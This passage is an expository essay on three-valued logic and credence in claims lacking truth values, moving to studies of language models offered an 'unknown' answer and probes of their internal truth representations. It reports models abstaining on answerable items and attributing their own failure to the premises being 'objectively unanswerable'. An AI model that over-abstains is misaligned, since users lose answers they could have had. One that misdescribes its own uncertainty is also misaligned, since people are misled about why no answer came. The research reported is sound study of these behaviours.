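In the last row, Kleene's conditional gives the lowest value and Łukasiewicz's gives the highest. If "George is single" and "A mosquito annoyed Caesar" both have a probability of ½, the probability of "If George is single, a mosquito annoyed Caesar" can be anything from ½ to 1. A speaker who follows Łukasiewicz's table therefore claims too much, while one who follows Kleene's is as cautious as possible.

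Łukasiewicz worked on probability before he invented three-valued logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a short book on the subject that he published in German before the First World War. The book deals with "indefinite" propositions such as "x is a black ball in this urn", which are true for some values of x and false for others. The truth value of such a proposition is the share of values of x that make it true. If the urn holds five black balls and five white ones, "x is black" and "x is white" each have the value ½, but "x is black and x is white" has the value 0, so this early theory was not truth-functional.

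In 1930 he wrote that he preferred the infinitely valued logic to all the others, and he compared its values to the degrees of possibility in probability theory. But he added that the logic's relation to the calculus of probabilities "awaits further inquiry". The table shows part of that relation. When two claims are combined, his connectives give limits on the probability of the combined claim, but the probability itself also depends on how the two claims are related.

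### How much a gap counts

So far, every claim has been true or false. Now suppose a user asks a model whether Sam is rich, and the model knows little about Sam's finances. It assigns a probability of 0.2 to Sam being clearly rich, 0.1 to Sam being clearly not rich, and 0.7 to Sam being a borderline case. Suppose also that borderline claims lack a truth value. How confident should the model be that Sam is rich?

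The philosopher Hartry Field would set the model's credence in "Sam is rich" at 0.2. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (Field 2000), the credence in a claim is the probability that it is *determinately* true. The credence in "Sam is not rich" is then 0.1, and the remaining 0.7 is the probability that the matter is indeterminate. But the credence in "Sam is rich or Sam is not rich" is still 1, because Field keeps classical logic. The two credences add up to only 0.3, which breaks the ordinary rule that the probabilities of two incompatible claims add up to the probability of their disjunction.

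Field wanted to distinguish questions that nobody can answer from questions that have no determinate answer. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no measurement could reveal whether two distant events are simultaneous in an absolute sense, but Lorentz thought there was a fact about this and Einstein did not. Some details of the inside of a black hole may also be impossible to discover. On Field's account, someone who thinks that such a detail is a matter of fact has credences in the claim and its negation that add up to 1, even if nobody can find out which is true, whereas Sam's add up to less than 1.

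Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, treats Field's answer as one of several. The philosopher J. Robert G. Williams (not the journalist) asks how confident someone who knew everything should be in a claim with a gap. If the answer is g, the credence in p is

P(p is true) + g × P(p has a gap)

This is the average truth value of p, weighted by probability, with a gap counted as g. The next table gives the results for Sam. For "or" and "and", the first three rows use Kleene's tables and the last row uses supervaluations, which give Field's figures.

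| A gap counts as | p | not p | p or not p | p and not p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| ½ | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0, with supervaluations | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

Counting a gap as 1 suits Priest, who thinks that the liar sentence is both true and false, but it would let a model with an assertion threshold of 0.9 assert that Sam is rich. Counting it as ½ makes the credences in p and "not p" add up to 1, but gives a contradiction a credence of 0.35.

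Counting a gap as ½ also has an odd effect on learning. Williams updates on a claim by multiplying the probability of each possibility by the claim's truth value there, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the model learns that Sam is rich, the multiplication leaves "clearly rich" at 0.2, halves "borderline" from 0.7 to 0.35, and reduces "clearly not rich" to 0. After rescaling, the credence that Sam is rich is only about 0.68, whereas in ordinary probability theory it would be 1.

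Some philosophers would reject the question of which value g should take. Tim Maudlin uses K3 for paradoxes like the liar but holds that a gap gives no guidance about what to believe. If he is right, no value of g is correct, and the model can report only its three separate probabilities.

### Bets and accuracy

Two well-known arguments try to show that rational credences must obey the laws of probability, and Williams extends both to claims with gaps. The older one uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone considers fair individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a bet on a claim pays £1 if the claim is true, and someone with a credence of 0.2 in the claim will buy or sell the bet for 20p. Whether that person is safe depends on what the bet pays if the claim has a gap:

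- **A gap pays 50p.** Someone with Field's credences sells bets on "Sam is rich" and "Sam is not rich" for 30p in total. The two bets together always pay £1, so the seller loses 70p.
- **A gap pays nothing.** The same sale is no longer a sure loss, because the seller keeps the 30p if Sam is a borderline case. But now there is a Dutch book against someone who counts gaps as ½. That person pays 55p, 45p and 70p for bets on "rich", "not rich" and "borderline". Exactly one of them pays £1, so the buyer loses 70p.

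Williams credits the mathematician Jeff Paris with the general result that a person is safe from Dutch books exactly when their credences are average truth values, calculated with gaps given the same value as in the bets. *The laws of non-bivalent probability* (2006) also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for avoiding Dutch books when sentences can be true, false or neither.

Losing money isn't obviously a defect in someone's beliefs, so Joyce, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, argued from accuracy instead. If credences break the laws of probability, some other credences are closer to the truth however things turn out. We can check this for Sam by taking the credences in p and "not p", squaring each one's distance from the claim's truth value, and adding the squares. A smaller sum means the credences are more accurate.

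| Outcome | Credences 0.2 and 0.1 | Credences 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| p is true | 0.65 | 0.405 |
| p is false | 0.85 | 0.605 |
| Gap, counted as ½ | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Gap, counted as 0 | 0.05 | 0.505 |

If there are no gaps, or if a gap counts as ½, the credences 0.55 and 0.45 are more accurate than Field's in every case. If a gap counts as 0, Field's credences are more accurate when Sam is borderline. *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* (2012), also by Williams, proves the general result that rational credences are always weighted averages of the possible truth values. *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability* (Molinari, 2023) extends a related argument by the statistician Dennis Lindley to logics in which every status counts as either 1 or 0.

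Both arguments start from an assumed number for how much a gap should count and show which credences fit it, so they can't settle whether Field is right about Sam.

The accuracy argument is a problem for the view that open predictions have truth-value gaps. *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future* points out that if a gap counts as 0, someone who is certain that tomorrow's coin toss is open should have a credence of 0 in both heads and "not heads". If a gap counts as ½, every open event gets a credence of 0.5, however likely it is. The paper considers treating opinions about the future as beliefs within a kind of fiction, but finds major obstacles and suggests seeking another account of openness. In practice, forecasters avoid the problem by estimating whether a prediction will turn out true, whatever its status today.

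### When the bet is off

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed another way to settle a bet on a claim that is neither true nor false, which is to call it off and return the stakes. Historians usually date his three-valued theory to 1935, but Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti’s Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, found most of it in a typescript from September 1928. In the typescript, de Finetti imagines betting that if he throws a coin, it will land heads. If he never throws it, he can't claim to have won, even though the conditional is true in classical logic because its "if" part is false.

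In lectures from 1932, he used a football match in which a draw makes the bet void. "If one of the two teams wins, it will be team A" is then true if A wins, false if the other team wins, and indeterminate if they draw. Suppose the probabilities of these results are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A £1 bet at price x gains 1 − x if A wins, loses x if the other team wins, and otherwise changes nothing. It is fair if

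0.5(1 − x) − 0.2x = 0

so x = 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. This is the conditional probability that A wins, given that somebody does.

De Finetti's third value means that the condition for a bet failed, so it doesn't require a third kind of fact. "Team A wins" and "One of the teams wins" are each either true or false. The third value suits "Mary has stopped smoking" well, because a bet on it would naturally be off if Mary never smoked.

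If we treat Sam the same way, the fair price for "Sam is rich" is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. But this price doesn't reflect how likely a gap is. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.02 to true, 0.01 to false and 0.97 to a gap would give the same price, even though it assigns almost all its probability to Sam being a borderline case.

### No answer or an unknown answer

A model can avoid this loss of information by reporting separate probabilities that a claim is true, false or neither. It could report (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the claim that a coin hidden under a cup landed heads, and (0, 0, 1) for a claim it is certain is neither true nor false. If being neither counts as ½, the model's credence in both claims is 0.5, so a reader can't tell them apart from that number alone.

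With a threshold of 0.9, the model must not assert p or "not p" in either case. But with (0, 0, 1) it may assert that p is neither true nor false and tell the user that the question has no answer. With (0.5, 0.5, 0) that claim has probability 0, and the model should say "I don't know". It should also say "I don't know" about Sam, because 0.7 is below the threshold, though it could add that Sam is probably a borderline case.

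A model can also use the three probabilities to assert that one of two outcomes holds. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.02 to Mary having stopped smoking, 0.48 to her still smoking and 0.5 to her never having smoked. Neither of the last two is probable enough to assert alone, but their combined probability is 0.98, so the model can assert that Mary either still smokes or never smoked.

### Scoring three outcomes

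The Brier score extends to three outcomes. The outcome that occurred counts as 1 and the other two count as 0, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the model's probabilities. It ranges from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

| Forecast (true, false, neither) | Score if true | Score if false | Score if neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
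| (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) | 1.14 | 1.34 | 0.14 |

As with two outcomes, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its real probabilities. A model that confuses not knowing whether a claim is true with the claim having no truth value gets a worse score. If it reports (0, 0, 1) for the claim that a stranger was born in the first half of the year, it scores 2, whereas an honest (0.5, 0.5, 0) scores 0.5 (lower is better).

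This works only if the answer key sometimes contains "neither". If every answer in the key is "true" or "false", any probability the model puts on "neither" is wasted. For Sam, the model would do better by shifting its 0.7 to the other two outcomes in proportion, giving about (0.67, 0.33, 0). Its score would fall from 1.14 to 0.22 if p is true, and from 1.34 to 0.89 if p is false. Training on such a key would teach a model never to report a gap, much as tests that give no credit for "I don't know" teach models to guess.

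### Who decides which claims have gaps

Whoever writes the answer key must often take sides in philosophical disputes, such as whether "The present king of France is bald" is false, as Russell held, or neither true nor false, as Strawson held. For "Capital punishment is wrong", every possible answer is disputed.

Betting doesn't avoid this problem. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) note in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* that prediction markets are useful for claims whose truth will come out at a fixed time. Nobody will ever be able to settle a bet on Caesar's mosquito, but this doesn't show that the claim about it lacks a truth value.

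Examiners could restrict "neither" to cases that a rule settles in advance, as de Finetti did with the drawn match. For instance, they could announce that a claim that someone stopped smoking counts as "neither" if the person never smoked. A model can then learn the rule without deciding whether Strawson was right. For the continuum hypothesis, examiners could replace "neither true nor false" in the answer key with "neither provable nor refutable from the standard axioms", which mathematicians can check.

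Borderline cases are harder because there may be no sharp line between borderline rich and clearly rich. Field allows for people who are neither definitely rich, definitely not rich nor definitely borderline, so even an answer key with three options would be too simple. The examiners could poll a panel and record that, say, 60% of its members called Sam borderline. That would give them something definite to score, but the model would then be predicting the panel's votes.

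## Language models offered a third answer

Researchers can avoid disputes about which claims have gaps by asking what follows from given premises. *FOLIO* (2022) pairs 1,435 conclusions with 487 short stories that serve as premises, all written in both English and first-order logic (a logic that includes "all" and "some"). A conclusion is "true" if the premises entail it, "false" if they entail its negation, and "unknown" if they entail neither.

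In FOLIO, "unknown" is a claim about the premises, and it can be wrong. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct label for "The Picuris Mountains are in Texas" is "unknown", but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered "false". The mountains are in New Mexico, so the model was right about the geography, but its answer didn't follow from the premises.

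A model may also be unsure whether the premises entail a conclusion, and FOLIO has no label for that. A model that answers "unknown" for this reason is abstaining, but its answer looks the same as a claim that the premises neither entail nor contradict the conclusion.

### How the labels combine

FOLIO's labels follow the three-valued table for "not". Negating a conclusion swaps "true" and "false". If the premises entail neither the conclusion nor its negation, both are labeled "unknown".

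The table for "or" fails, as it did for the detective with two suspects. If the only premise is that the butler or the gardener did it, each suspect's guilt is "unknown", but "The butler or the gardener did it" is "true".

The table can give the wrong label only when both parts are "unknown". It then always gives ½, but the correct label may be "true".

### Asking about a claim and its negation

Language models don't always respect even the table for "not". A model may label a conclusion "true" and then, in a separate conversation, label its negation "true" as well. Huang and colleagues use such mismatches to correct the model's answers:

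1. Ask the model to label the conclusion and, separately, its negation.
2. If the labels fit together and are not both "unknown", accept them.
3. Otherwise, ask again about any "unknown" label. If the model still answers "unknown", it has to name the missing premise.
4. If only one label is definite, work out the other from it.
5. If both are still "unknown", ask whether the premises entail the conclusion, yes or no, and ask the same about its negation. The label changes only if the model answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.
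6. If both labels are definite but clash, ask the model to choose between them.

Two "unknown" labels are also consistent with each other, but accepting them immediately would be a mistake, because a model that always answered "unknown" would always be consistent.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 204 FOLIO items with GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| | GPT-5.2, one call | GPT-5.2, full method | Claude Sonnet 4.5, one call | Claude Sonnet 4.5, full method |
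|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 63.7% | 68.1% | 42.2% | 49.0% |
| "Unknown" on items with a definite answer | 41.5% | 36.3% | 72.6% | 53.3% |
| Coverage (items labelled "true" or "false") | 42.6% | 46.1% | 24.5% | 41.2% |
| Correct share of the "true" and "false" labels | 79.3% | 83.0% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| Definite labels on items that are really "unknown" | 8 | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| Average calls per item | 1 | 4.4 | 1 | 4.9 |

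The percentages imply that "unknown" is the correct answer for 69 of the 204 items, so a program that always answered "unknown" would score 34%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only slightly higher in single calls.

With the full method, GPT-5.2 gave nine more correct "true" or "false" labels and two fewer wrong ones, a clear improvement apart from the extra calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 22 more correct labels but also 12 more wrong ones. If we count every "unknown" as abstaining and subtract c points for each wrong answer, as in the threshold rule, the method helps Claude only if c is below about 1.8.

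Newer models have superseded both of these models. The test was also unusually restrictive, because the models saw logical formulas instead of English and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues didn't check whether asking the original question four or five times and taking the most common answer would work as well. An earlier version of their method made three calls per item and was no more accurate than a single call, so extra calls alone are not enough.

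The labelling instructions told the models not to answer "unknown" just because they were unsure of their own reasoning. GPT-5.2 still did so, or misjudged the premises, on 41.5% of the items with a definite answer.

### When the extra option changes the answer

Offering a third answer can itself make models abstain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 500 items from FOLIO and 500 from FLD, a set of computer-generated logic puzzles. Every item was true or false, so "Unknown" was never correct. They tested three small, cheap models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) with and without that option, then varied its wording and position.

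| Change to the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Add "Unknown" to "True" and "False" | Accuracy falls by 19.8 points, to about 60%, and models choose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time |
| Add "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions | Accuracy falls by 1.2 points |
| Label the three answers A, B and C | Abstention changes by at most 6.3 points |
| Replace "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" | No significant change in abstention |
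| Replace "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" | Abstention changes by at most 6.2 points |
| Put "Unknown" first or second instead of third | Abstention varies by at most 4.1 points |

Most surprisingly, models also abstained when the third option was a random word. One model wrote that it couldn't determine the truth value and would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers abstention whatever it means, and that models may be imitating abstention. But "Cerulean" makes no sense as an answer to a true-or-false question, and choosing it is the only way for a model to abstain. The result shows that models can infer what a third option is for, and they may still be uncertain when they choose it.

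Ling and colleagues also repeated the items on which the models had abstained, this time without the extra option. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they reliably answered some items correctly and guessed on the rest, the first group made up about 32% of the items, since 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66. But the models may instead have assigned a probability of about 66% to each answer. Abstaining would then be sensible if a wrong answer lost more than about 1.9 times as many points as a right one gained. The prompts didn't state a penalty, so they left open how cautious the models should be.

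Accuracy on the repeated items also varied widely around the average. GPT-5.4-nano scored 52.5% on FLD, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Its abstentions there therefore look well founded, although Ling and colleagues call its 69.4% abstention rate on FLD the clearest case against genuine uncertainty. At the other extreme, accuracy reached 83.4% for one combination of model and dataset, so that model had abstained on many questions it could answer.

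Better evidence that the format matters comes from LogiQA, a reasoning test with four options. GPT-5.4-nano got 50.6% right without the extra option. After the same correction for guessing, that falls to about a third, compared with about a quarter on FLD. Yet the model abstained on only 5.6% of the LogiQA questions, compared with 69% on FLD, so a user can't treat the abstention rate as a measure of how many answers the model can get without guessing. The model seems to abstain too little on LogiQA rather than too much on FLD.

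An "unknown" response still carries some information. The models chose "unknown" on 85.1% of the items for which it was the correct label. If a third of the items in a test were "unknown", as in the FOLIO sample above, these rates would make an "unknown" response correct about 55% of the time.

When Ling and colleagues asked the models to explain their abstentions on the true-or-false items, the models chose "objectively unanswerable" over their own inability in at least 94.6% of cases. This explanation was always wrong, because every item had an answer. The confusion is the same as before, since the models reported their own failure to find an answer as a fact about the premises.

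Bigger models may do better. In tests of Google's Gemma 4 family, instruction tuning (post-training on examples of good responses) made the smaller versions abstain more but had little effect on the two largest. Written reasoning may help too. Ling's three models wrote out their reasoning and answered "Unknown" on 15% to 22% of FOLIO items, compared with 41.5% and 72.6% for the larger models that Huang and colleagues tested without written reasoning. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to reasoning alone.

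### A chatbot that computes with "maybe"

In these experiments the model picks the third answer itself. Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering*, calculate it with Kleene's tables instead. Their system answers questions about written rules, such as who is eligible for a government loan, and asks the user for more information when it needs to. It works in four stages:

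1. A small program checks whether the user's question is relevant to the rule.
2. A language model, Llama 3 70B, breaks the rule down into yes-or-no questions and combines them into a formula with "and", "or" and "not".
3. A smaller language model reads the user's description of their situation and gives each question the value true, false or "maybe".
4. The system calculates the value of the formula in K3. It answers "yes" if the formula is true and "no" if it is false. If the value is "maybe", it asks the user one of the questions that are still open.

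Suppose a loan is available to people who live in a disaster area and need to repair their home or replace their belongings. If the user lives elsewhere, the formula is false whatever the other answers are, so the system says "no" without asking further questions. If the user lives in the area but hasn't described the damage, the formula is "maybe" and the system asks about it.

Truth tables don't capture ignorance in general, but K3's errors are fairly harmless here. If the yes-or-no answers and the formula are right, K3 never produces a wrong "yes" or "no". The only error is that the system sometimes asks an unnecessary question. Suppose a benefit goes to anyone who is single and to anyone who is not single but has a low income. A user with a low income qualifies whatever their marital status. But if that status is unknown, K3 gives the formula "single, or not single and low income" the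 value ½, so the system asks about it.

The system can sometimes avoid this because it has the language model write several formulas, groups those that are logically equivalent, and keeps the shortest formula from the largest group. "Single or low income" is equivalent in classical logic and gives "yes" immediately.

Erwin and colleagues tested the system on ShARC, a set of conversations based on 948 extracts from government websites. The system had to answer "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", or ask a follow-up question. It chose correctly 79.0% of the time on the development set and 70.2% on the test set. The best competing system scored 80.5% and 77.9%, but it was trained on thousands of examples, whereas Llama had only 20 in its prompt.

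The weak point is translating English into logic. Given the rule and the right yes-or-no questions, Llama wrote a correct formula about 92% of the time. When it also had to find the questions, the rate fell to 40–45%. In a check of 160 errors on ShARC, 29% came from a wrong formula and 28% from misreading the user's situation.

Some of the answers marked wrong were defensible. Erwin and colleagues judged that this was true of 36% of the answers they checked. Under one rule, for example, sales to charities are exempt from tax, and the system often asked whether the buyer was an eligible charity. This question was marked wrong every time because ShARC's answer key was written on the assumption that the buyer was one.

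The results don't show that the tables improved accuracy, because they include no comparison with Llama answering the same questions directly. The tables' clearer advantage is that someone can read the formula and see which missing fact led to the follow-up question.

### Separate questions about support and refutation

A single third value also can't distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence, which is why Belnap's computer had separate values for "both" and "neither". In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) get these values by asking a language model whether it can verify a claim and, separately, whether it can refute it. They ask each question several times and take the majority answer.

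| Can verify | Can refute | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Count the claim as true |
| No | Yes | Count the claim as false |
| Yes | Yes | Abstain because the evidence conflicts |
| No | No | Abstain because evidence is missing |

They tested six models on 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 400 from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Half of the answers were right. For comparison, the models also judged each pair with a single "true" or "false". The scores are macro F1, which gives equal weight to the "true" and "false" answers and is roughly the same as accuracy on a balanced test.

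| Test and models | Score, one question | Score, two questions | Coverage, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 58.9% |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50.4% |
| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58.4% |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 49.9% |

The score rose by about 0.06 on average, but the models abstained on almost half of the pairs. The second question also roughly doubled the number of tokens and made each judgement take 2.6 to 3 times as long.

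Whether this is worthwhile again depends on the penalty for errors. If we treat the scores as accuracies, the larger models gave about 66 right and 34 wrong answers per 100 SimpleQA pairs with one question, and about 43 right and 15 wrong with two. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, asking two questions therefore scores higher when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.2 points. Above about 2.8 points, abstaining on everything would be better. Allen and colleagues did not test whether a confidence threshold that gave the same coverage would have been more accurate, so it isn't clear that asking two questions is better than using one probability.

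In Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), an extended journal version with the same title, the two kinds of abstention turn out to depend heavily on the model. On SimpleQA, with one of the prompts, GPT models said that they could both verify and refute a claim 59.0% of the time, and almost never said that they could do neither. Claude models gave "both" 19.6% of the time and "neither" 30.4%. The claims were the same, so the difference must come from the models. GPT models may simply have been more inclined to answer "yes" to each question. (These were models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date.)

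Allen and colleagues' logic also has a third value, "undefined", for each of the two questions. They use it when a response contains neither of the two permitted phrases, for instance because the connection failed. This never happened in 14,400 evaluations, so all the abstentions came from pairs of ordinary yes-or-no answers.

Allen and colleagues think their results support Ian Rumfitt's view that assertion and denial are equally basic acts. This seems to go beyond what the results show, because a model that answers "refuted" has made an assertion about the claim, and Frege could accept that without recognizing denial as a separate act.

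The pairs are most useful for reasoning from many claims at once. The 2025 paper had no complete reasoning program, but the journal version describes one and tests it on 228 statements about medicines. Some were deliberately false rules, such as the rule that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are not addictive. The program derived 712 further statements and queried GPT-4o on whether it could verify or refute each one.

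The program found 92 conflicts between a statement and GPT-4o's judgement, including 25 over opioids that the rules had classed as non-addictive. In classical logic, a single contradiction would have entailed every statement about every drug, but here the conflicts stayed local. The run took less than 13 minutes. Allen and colleagues don't report how many false statements the program missed, which matters for judging it as a safety tool.

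The paper's title refers to proofs that the logic is sound and complete, which cover the reasoning steps, not the model's judgements. If GPT-4o wrongly verifies a claim, valid steps can lead to further errors. The logic also has the usual problem with truth tables. GPT-4o could neither verify nor refute that aspirin is safe for the heart, so "Aspirin is safe for the heart or it isn't" also gets the value "neither".

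### Scores for truth, indeterminacy and falsity

Florentin Smarandache's neutrosophic logic replaces a single truth value with three scores between 0 and 1, for truth, indeterminacy and falsity. Unlike probabilities, the scores don't have to add up to 1. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, asked four OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-4o mini, to score five sentences:

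- "This sentence is false."
- "The number of stars in the universe is even."
- "John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall."
- A sentence saying that a lie told to save an innocent person is both right and wrong.
- "It will rain in New York tomorrow."

Five repetitions per model and sentence gave 100 sets of scores. The scores added up to more than 1 in 66 of those sets, a result the paper calls "hyper-truth". The rate was highest for the sentence about lying, at 95%.

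Three random scores between 0 and 1 would add up to more than 1 about 83% of the time, which is more often than the models' scores did (66%). If we picture the three scores as a point in a cube with sides of length 1, the points whose coordinates add up to 1 or less fill a sixth of the cube. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache argue that 66% shows a systematic tendency, but they mistakenly assume that random scores would add up to more than 1 only half the time.

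The prompt also told the models that the scores need not add up to 1 and that a statement could be partly true, partly false and partly indeterminate at once. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache accept that the sums partly reflect the models following the prompt, and they don't claim to have found a hidden state inside the models.

Their stronger claim is that separate scores can distinguish ignorance from paradox, whereas probabilities blur the two, but their results suggest the opposite. They also asked the models for three probabilities that add up to 1, and the table compares the average scores for two of the sentences.

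| Sentence and method | Truth | Indeterminacy | Falsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This sentence is false", free scores | 0.12 | 0.865 | 0.37 |
| Number of stars, free scores | 0.16 | 0.865 | 0.28 |
| "This sentence is false", probabilities | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Number of stars, probabilities | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The free scores for the paradox and the unknown fact are almost the same. When the models gave probabilities instead, they assigned the middle option 0.90 for the paradox but only 0.48 for the unknown fact about the stars. This is weak evidence, since there was only one sentence of each kind. The free scores may have failed because the prompt defined indeterminacy as the degree to which the truth value is "unknown, undetermined, or inherently uncertain". That definition covers both a speaker's ignorance and a truth-value gap, so a high score could mean either.

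The sentence about lying has a different problem. It already says that lying is both right and wrong, so a model that fully accepts it should give it 1 for truth and 0 for falsity. The paper instead takes high scores for both truth and falsity as a sign that the models rate lying as both right and wrong.

Mason (2026), in *From Scalars to Tensors*, ran a similar experiment on models from five other companies and found sums above 1 in 84% of responses, about the same share as random scores would give. Mason also noticed that the scores often fail to separate different kinds of uncertainty. Mistral Medium 3.1 usually gave both the liar sentence and the one about the stars 0 for truth, 1 for indeterminacy and 0 for falsity.

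Mason's remedy was to have the models also list what they couldn't evaluate and why. Mistral mentioned self-reference for the liar sentence and, for the stars, said that nobody can count them. In every model, the two lists shared less than 10% of their vocabulary. The low overlap alone proves little, since a list about a paradox and a list about stars would use different words anyway.

Two further tests better show whether the scores reflect anything besides the prompt. In the first, Mason gave three of the models sentences that are certainly true: "2+2=4", "All bachelors are unmarried" and "It is raining or it is not raining". The prompt still required at least one limitation, but the average indeterminacy fell from 0.74 to 0.03, so the scores depend on the sentence as well as the prompt. They also don't follow the three-valued table for "or", under which a speaker who didn't know the weather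 would have to give the rain sentence ½.

In the second test, Mason removed the neutrosophic instructions and asked the models to identify any difficulties in deciding whether each statement was true. Each model's responses included all ten themes from the earlier lists. Mason concludes that the scores make existing assessments easier to compare. But a user who wants to know why a model is abstaining would learn more from the models' plain-language answers than from the scores.

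Neither study checks the scores against an answer key, as one would check probabilities for calibration. Such a test would need many sentences, some true, some false, some whose truth the model doesn't know, and some that lack a truth value under an agreed rule. It could measure whether the scores predict the category of sentences the model hasn't seen.

In *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, a follow-up from November 2026, Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache look for the three scores in a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They report that their first tests produced three striking patterns, including more activity associated with refutation when the evidence conflicted. They then added a control for the prompt's template, since a fixed pattern of words can produce such effects by itself.

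## Whether models represent a third status internally

A model's answer to a question depends partly on the wording and on the options it is offered. To avoid relying on the answer, researchers can train a probe on the model's internal activations. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to choose a label. The weights define a direction in a space with one dimension per number. A truth probe gives a high total to statements whose activations lie far along this direction and a low total to those whose activations lie in the opposite direction.

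### Probes with two truth values

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a truth probe without telling it which answers were right. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and had the probe assign them probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true. Training minimized the sum of two penalties:

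- (p₁ − (1 − p₂))², which is 0 if the probabilities add up to 1
- min(p₁, p₂)², which is 0 if at least one of them is 0

Without the second penalty, the probe could have given every statement a probability of 0.5. Burns and colleagues describe that penalty as the law of excluded middle, "every statement must be either true or false", though the quoted principle is bivalence. The total penalty is 0 when a statement and its negation get probabilities of 1 and 0, and 0.25 when both get 0.5. It would be 0.5 for Field's credences of 0.2 and 0.1 about whether Sam, who may be borderline rich, is rich or not.

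The probe's training pushes it to classify every statement as true or false, so it can't detect a third status. This did no harm in the tests, where every question had one of two answers. The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers.

### Three probes instead of one

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, looked directly for a third status in 16 open models from 2024 with about 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used 22,655 short statements about which country a city is in, which illness a drug treats, or what a word means. About half of the statements were negated.

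The "neither" statements use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A program made the names by recombining short pieces of real ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then discarded names they found in databases or word lists, and also checked the city, country, drug and disease names with web searches.

One probe separates true statements from all the others, a second separates false statements, and a third separates "neither" statements. A further step converts the three results into probabilities, and conformal prediction determines when the combined probe should abstain. The probes read every token, whereas most earlier probes read only the last, which is often a full stop. The token that makes a statement true or false can come earlier, such as the country's name in a statement about where a city is.

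For comparison, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used conformal prediction to let three ordinary true-or-false probes abstain on statements that don't resemble the true or false ones used to calibrate them. The probes still often labelled "neither" statements true or false with high confidence. In Llama-3-8B, for example, one probe separated true and false city statements well, but it also assigned one of those labels with high confidence to most statements about invented cities.

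The three-way probe did much better. The table gives its average scores across the models, where 1 means every label was right and 0 is no better than chance. The scores come from each model's best layer, so they are slightly inflated.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on drugs | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Drugs | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

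Activations for "neither" statements differ from those for both true and false ones, and much of this difference holds across subjects.

### Are truth and falsity opposites?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also compared the arrow for "true" with the arrow for "false" by computing their effective rank, which measures how many dimensions the two span. The effective rank would be 1 if the arrows pointed in exactly opposite directions and 2 if they were at right angles. The average was 1.93, which the researchers take to show that models don't encode truth and falsity as simple opposites.

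This may largely result from how the probes were trained. Suppose the true, false and "neither" statements form three clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The arrow that best separates the "true" corner from the other two is then at 120 degrees to the arrow for the "false" corner, not 180. On the usual definition, two arrows of equal length at that angle have an effective rank of 1.93, the same as the figure in the study. The real clusters are surely less tidy, but the arrows would not be opposite whenever the "neither" statements formed a cluster off to one side, for whatever reason.

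The probes also had to ignore the earlier words in each statement, such as "The city of", so the "true" and "false" directions both had to point away from those words. This shared requirement may explain why a simpler three-way probe that used only the last token had a lower effective rank, 1.73.

### Steering along the "true" arrow

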